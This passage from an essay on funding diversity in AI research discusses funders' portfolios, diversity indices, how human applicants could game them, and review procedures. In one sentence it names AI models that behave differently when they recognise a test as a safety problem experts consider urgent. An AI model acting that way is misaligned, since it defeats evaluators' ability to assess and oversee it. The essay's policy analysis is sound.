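AI safety funders also seem to rely on expert judgement. In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project the same year with £15 million and sought ideas from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. Neither appears to have chosen its topics by measuring diversity. Recruiting from other disciplines could still increase diversity, since many of the people who revived neural networks in the 1980s came from outside AI.

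The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its programme directors wide freedom to choose a research direction. It allocated £59 million to Safeguarded AI, which works on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. The programme is narrow, but a funder that concentrates on a neglected approach can make the whole field more diverse.

Suppose a field spends £900 million on approach A and £50 million on approach B, and a new funder has £50 million to spend. The table gives effective numbers of order 2.

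| New funder's choice | Funder's own portfolio | Whole field |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the money equally | 2.0 | 1.16 |
| Spend everything on B | 1.0 | 1.22 |

The field's effective number was 1.11 before the funder arrived. Spending everything on B raises it about twice as much as dividing the money equally, although it gives the funder's own portfolio the lowest possible diversity. A rule requiring each funder to diversify its own grants would discourage the more useful choice.

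Expert agreement can be a poor way to find neglected approaches. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It combines existing research proposals, was revised over several rounds of comments, and aims to record points of broad agreement. This process can identify problems that many experts consider urgent, such as AI models that behave differently when they recognise a test, but it is less likely to include approaches with only a few supporters.

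The document also covers only general-purpose AI, such as language models, and leaves out narrow systems such as self-driving cars. It includes some alternatives to current designs, such as supervising AI agents with AI systems that do not act on their own. But its account of how the contributors chose their priorities does not describe any measurement of how much work each agenda already receives. Such a measurement could have helped them find important problems that hardly anyone was working on.

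### Why funders find it hard to intervene

The OECD essay identifies three barriers to supporting alternatives in AI. Policymakers have strong incentives to exploit the technology that already works, they often lack the expertise to choose among alternatives, and companies spend far more than governments do.

EPSRC's experience illustrates the problem of incentives. When it marked synthetic organic chemistry for reduction in 2011, chemists objected so strongly that it had to consult them again. In its last round of decisions, in 2012, it chose only five of 52 subjects to grow and five to shrink, according to Jump (2012), in *Juggling act earns EPSRC mixed reviews*. An approach with a dozen researchers has far fewer people to defend it than a large field does, and their responses are unlikely to make up much of a consultation.

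A lack of information is harder to overcome. An index may show that symbolic reasoning has few researchers, but a funder also needs to know which symbolic projects are promising and whether they lack money, hardware or good ideas. The people best able to judge often work on the approach themselves and would benefit if it got more funding. Experts from the dominant approach have less to gain, but may know little about the alternative's recent progress.

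Public budgets are also small compared with company spending. UKRI's £1.6 billion AI budget comes to about £400 million a year, and the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to computing for 2026 is close to a hundred times as much. Even if UKRI spent its whole AI budget on alternatives to the dominant paradigm, a diversity index weighted by money would barely change.

But sustaining research on an alternative costs much less than matching the companies' spending. If a researcher costs £150,000 a year, 300 researchers would cost £45 million, or about 11 per cent of UKRI's annual commitment to AI. Large experiments would add to this cost, but a funder could start with small ones and give more to the approaches that did well. A funder with this aim should track the number of active researchers and the resources they have, rather than the approach's share of total spending.

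Funding a new topic may not produce a lasting change either. Madsen and a colleague compared British researchers who won grants for topics their funders had prioritised with similar researchers who won ordinary grants. Those with priority grants moved further from their earlier work during the grant, but afterwards both groups returned to their old topics to a similar extent. The grants were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups may have affected the result. Even so, the study suggests that a single short grant is unlikely to build a permanent community around an alternative. Permanent posts and repeated funding might work better.

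### How applicants could game an index

If a diversity index affected funding, applicants would have a reason to relabel their work. Suppose a funder supports 90 projects on deep learning and 10 on symbolic reasoning, which gives an effective number of 1.22 at order 2. It then announces that it will favour symbolic projects. Twenty deep-learning teams add a few hand-written rules to their systems and call them symbolic. The split becomes 70 to 30 and the effective number rises to 1.72, although the research has hardly changed.

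Dividing the credit for hybrid projects would help. If the funder counted each of the 20 projects as one-tenth symbolic, the effective number would rise only to 1.27. But applicants would have a reason to exaggerate the symbolic part, and the funder would need specialists to check their descriptions.

A funder could also classify grants by the papers they produce. Madsen preferred papers to proposals partly because papers show what researchers did with the money. But papers take years to appear, and many grants have none on record. In Madsen's British data, researchers had reported publications for only 36,559 of 97,861 grants. Judging projects by their papers could also make risky alternatives look weaker than they are, because projects that fail may produce no papers.

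Measures based on the meaning of a text may be harder to manipulate by changing only the wording. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, calculated how far each grant abstract was from the abstracts the same agency had funded the previous year. They also had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021 without changing the scientific content. This changed the wording substantially but left the average distance almost the same.

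This check is useful, but it doesn't test deliberate gaming, because the model was asked to rewrite the abstracts, not to make the projects sound unusual. An applicant seeking a higher score could exaggerate a minor part of the project or invent a connection to a neglected field. Distance from last year's grants is also different from diversity. If every applicant moved to the same new topic, each proposal would look distinctive while the funder's portfolio became narrower.

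Applicants may now be moving in the opposite direction, toward less distinctive proposals. Qian and colleagues estimated the use of language models from typical word patterns in NSF and NIH grants, and compared grants by the same researcher. Compared with light use (the 25th percentile), heavy use (the 75th) was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points for NSF awards and 4 for NIH awards. The rewriting test suggests that the ideas, as well as the wording, were less distinctive. However, language models may not be the cause, since researchers might use them more for proposals that were already conventional.

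Qian and colleagues also had confidential data from two universities on both funded and unfunded proposals. At NIH, the same increase in language-model use was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher. They found no clear difference at NSF. If proposals that resemble past winners do better at some agencies, a funder that wants more diversity may first need to check whether its reviewers are discouraging unusual work.

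A funding agency under pressure to show diversity could game an index too, by splitting neural networks into ten categories and reporting each separately. To prevent this, someone outside the agency should set the categories, and whenever the categories change, the agency should publish the results under both the old and new ones.

### Using measures to start a review

These problems are less serious if a falling index leads to a review instead of an automatic change in funding. In the earlier hypothetical example of 100 fields, an index raised 38 alarms, 30 of them false. Automatically moving money after each alarm would disrupt those 30 fields without good reason, while reviewing them would take some of the funder's time and still give it a chance to help the eight fields that had settled too early. Applicants would also gain less from relabelling, because reviewers could read the proposals.

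In 2014, EPSRC compared its subjects' shares with its plans, then drew up 16 action plans for subjects that had moved in the wrong direction, faced a changed funding environment or missed other goals. It did not set a formula for correcting them. A funder worried about lock-in could follow the same procedure for research approaches instead of subjects, and start a review when the number of active groups working on an approach fell below a fixed level.

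The reviewers would need to find out whether researchers left the approach because of good evidence against it or because they lacked funding, hardware or jobs. They could also ask how long it would take to rebuild the approach if everyone stopped working on it. A small grant to test it fairly might then be more useful than a permanent share of the budget.

The main objection is that expert review brings back the bias the index was meant to correct. If most reviewers work on deep learning, they may conclude that the alternatives deserved to decline. A funder could reduce this risk by including researchers who recently left the declining approach, people who might use it, and specialists from neighbouring fields. It could also require the panel to publish its reasons, so that supporters of the declining approach could challenge them and later reviewers could check whether the panel was right.
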